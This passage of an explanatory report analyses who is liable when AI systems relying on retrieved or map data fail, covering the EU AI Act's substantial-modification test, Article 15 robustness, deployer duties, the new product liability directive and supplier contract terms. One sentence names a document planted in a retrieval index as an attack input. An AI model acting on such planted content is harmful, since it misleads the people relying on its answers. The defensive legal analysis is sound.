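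Driving systems built as a single AI model depend less on HD maps, but Japan has raised the problem that investigators find it harder to establish why these systems failed. Removing the map supplier might therefore leave fewer parties to blame without making the cause of a failure any clearer.

### The EU AI Act and changing sources

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess who can get a loan. Most AI shop assistants and search services are not high-risk. The requirements don't apply directly to cars either, although the EU must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

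Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system is on the market that meets one of two conditions:

- The original assessment didn't foresee or plan the change, and it affects the system's compliance with the Act.
- It alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

The Act doesn't mention retrieval sources, so applying this definition to them takes some interpretation. Suppose a hiring tool looks up which foreign diplomas are equivalent to local ones. If the developer described a nightly refresh of that list in the original assessment, the refresh is a planned change, so it is probably not a substantial modification. If an employer later connects the tool to the open web, that change is more likely to be one, because it was unplanned and could easily make the tool less accurate. An employer who makes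 a substantial modification also takes on the developer's legal duties.

The hardest case is when the list's publisher changes its criteria without telling anyone. The tool now ranks people differently, but neither the developer nor the employer has done anything. If the list is part of the AI system, the system has changed. But the Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and bases its output on, and a retrieved document fits that definition well. On this reading, only the inputs have changed, and no new assessment is due.

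The developer would still have duties under Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and to be as resilient as possible to errors in their environment. The article also covers deliberate attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. A document planted in a retrieval index is such an input, although it isn't "data poisoning", the article's term for manipulation of training data. A developer who protected only the training data would therefore probably not comply.

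The Act does require systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features to log which reference database they searched. Extending this rule to other high-risk systems that look things up would make wrong answers much easier to trace.

### Should the operator answer for every source it chooses?

There is a good case for holding the operator responsible. It chose the source and benefits from the system. It also knows what the system does with each entry, while a publisher may not know that an AI system reads its page. An injured person can usually identify the company whose service they used, but may never find the author of a false page in another country. If operators were not liable for errors from outside sources, they would have less reason to pay for well-maintained ones, because other people would suffer the harm caused by bad ones.

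Operators can reply that nobody can inspect a source that changes hourly without notice. If 1% of a 100,000-page index changed every hour, checking the changes at two minutes a page would take 33 hours of work each hour. The operator would also have to find out which 1,000 pages had changed. If 500 operators used the same source, each would have to repeat work that the supplier could do once.

This reply convincingly answers the claim that an operator was careless because it missed one bad entry. It is a much weaker reason not to compensate the person who was harmed. A company can be liable for a defective product without having been careless, on the grounds that it is better able than the customer to insure against the loss. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether responsibility means blame or the duty to pay.

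An operator that can't check the entries can still decide what the system may do with them. If a source changes hourly without notice, the operator can use it to suggest restaurants but not drug dosages. But for some tasks, every useful source is like this. A taxi fleet would probably be less safe if its operator rejected live reports of road closures because it couldn't verify them. It would be fairer to judge the operator on whether it kept records, limited the effect of any single report and let the cars' sensors override the map.

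The AI Act takes a similar position on operators, which it calls deployers. They must make sure input data are relevant and representative, but only to the extent that they control the data. An employer who selects the documents for a hiring tool would have this duty, but might not if the developer selected them. The rule is less clear when an employer chooses a website as a source but has no influence over what it publishes.

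EU product liability law makes manufacturers mainly responsible for physical harm. A new directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require the injured person to prove fault. Its introduction gives the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a service that can be part of a product, in which case the data supplier may be liable alongside the carmaker. But the introduction excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book. The directive therefore probably covers a traffic feed built into a car but not a web page that a chatbot happens to read.

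### What contracts can settle

An operator or carmaker that has paid for harm may try to recover the money from its supplier. Whether it can depends largely on the contract, and standard terms give it little basis for a claim. Google's terms for Google Maps and Google Earth warn users that real conditions may differ from the map and that they use it at their own risk. They also forbid connecting the service to other companies' products for controlling autonomous vehicles, except through features that Google provides. The data licence for OpenStreetMap, a map maintained by volunteers, disclaims any warranty of accuracy and excludes liability as far as the law allows.

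These terms are reasonable for a free service, since a volunteer who draws a road on a map can't insure a taxi fleet. But they mean a developer who builds on such a map bears nearly all the risk. Palantir took a similar position on the data behind the Minab strike.

A paying customer can negotiate better terms. The AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components or services, covering the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. Suppliers who offer components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so many of the suppliers that offer the fewest guarantees may also have no duty to provide this information or access.

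The most useful contract term is probably one that requires the supplier to give notice of changes, as long as it specifies which changes need notice. Customers who get an alert for every minor correction will soon ignore them all. For a map, the contract could require advance notice of a new data format and immediate notice of a wrong speed limit. Access to old versions would also help, because an operator can't prove that an entry was wrong in March if the supplier keeps only the current version.

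An accuracy warranty can be hard to enforce. Suppose a supplier promises that 98% of its speed limits are correct, and the customer checks 400 of them and finds 12 errors, or 3%. If the true error rate were 2%, a sample of 400 would contain 12 or more errors about 11% of the time, so the supplier can plausibly blame chance. If the customer checked 5,000 and found the same 3% error rate, chance would be a very poor explanation. The warranty also counts every error equally, although showing 100 km/h outside a school is far worse than showing 30 km/h on an empty road.

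A customer may recover little, even for a clear breach, if the contract caps the supplier's liability. If the cap equals an annual fee of €200,000 and a faulty update causes €5 million of harm, the customer has to cover the other €4.8 million. A higher cap would give the supplier more reason to check its data, but it would also raise the price, and a small supplier might go bankrupt before paying. The cap binds only the companies that agreed to it. Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.
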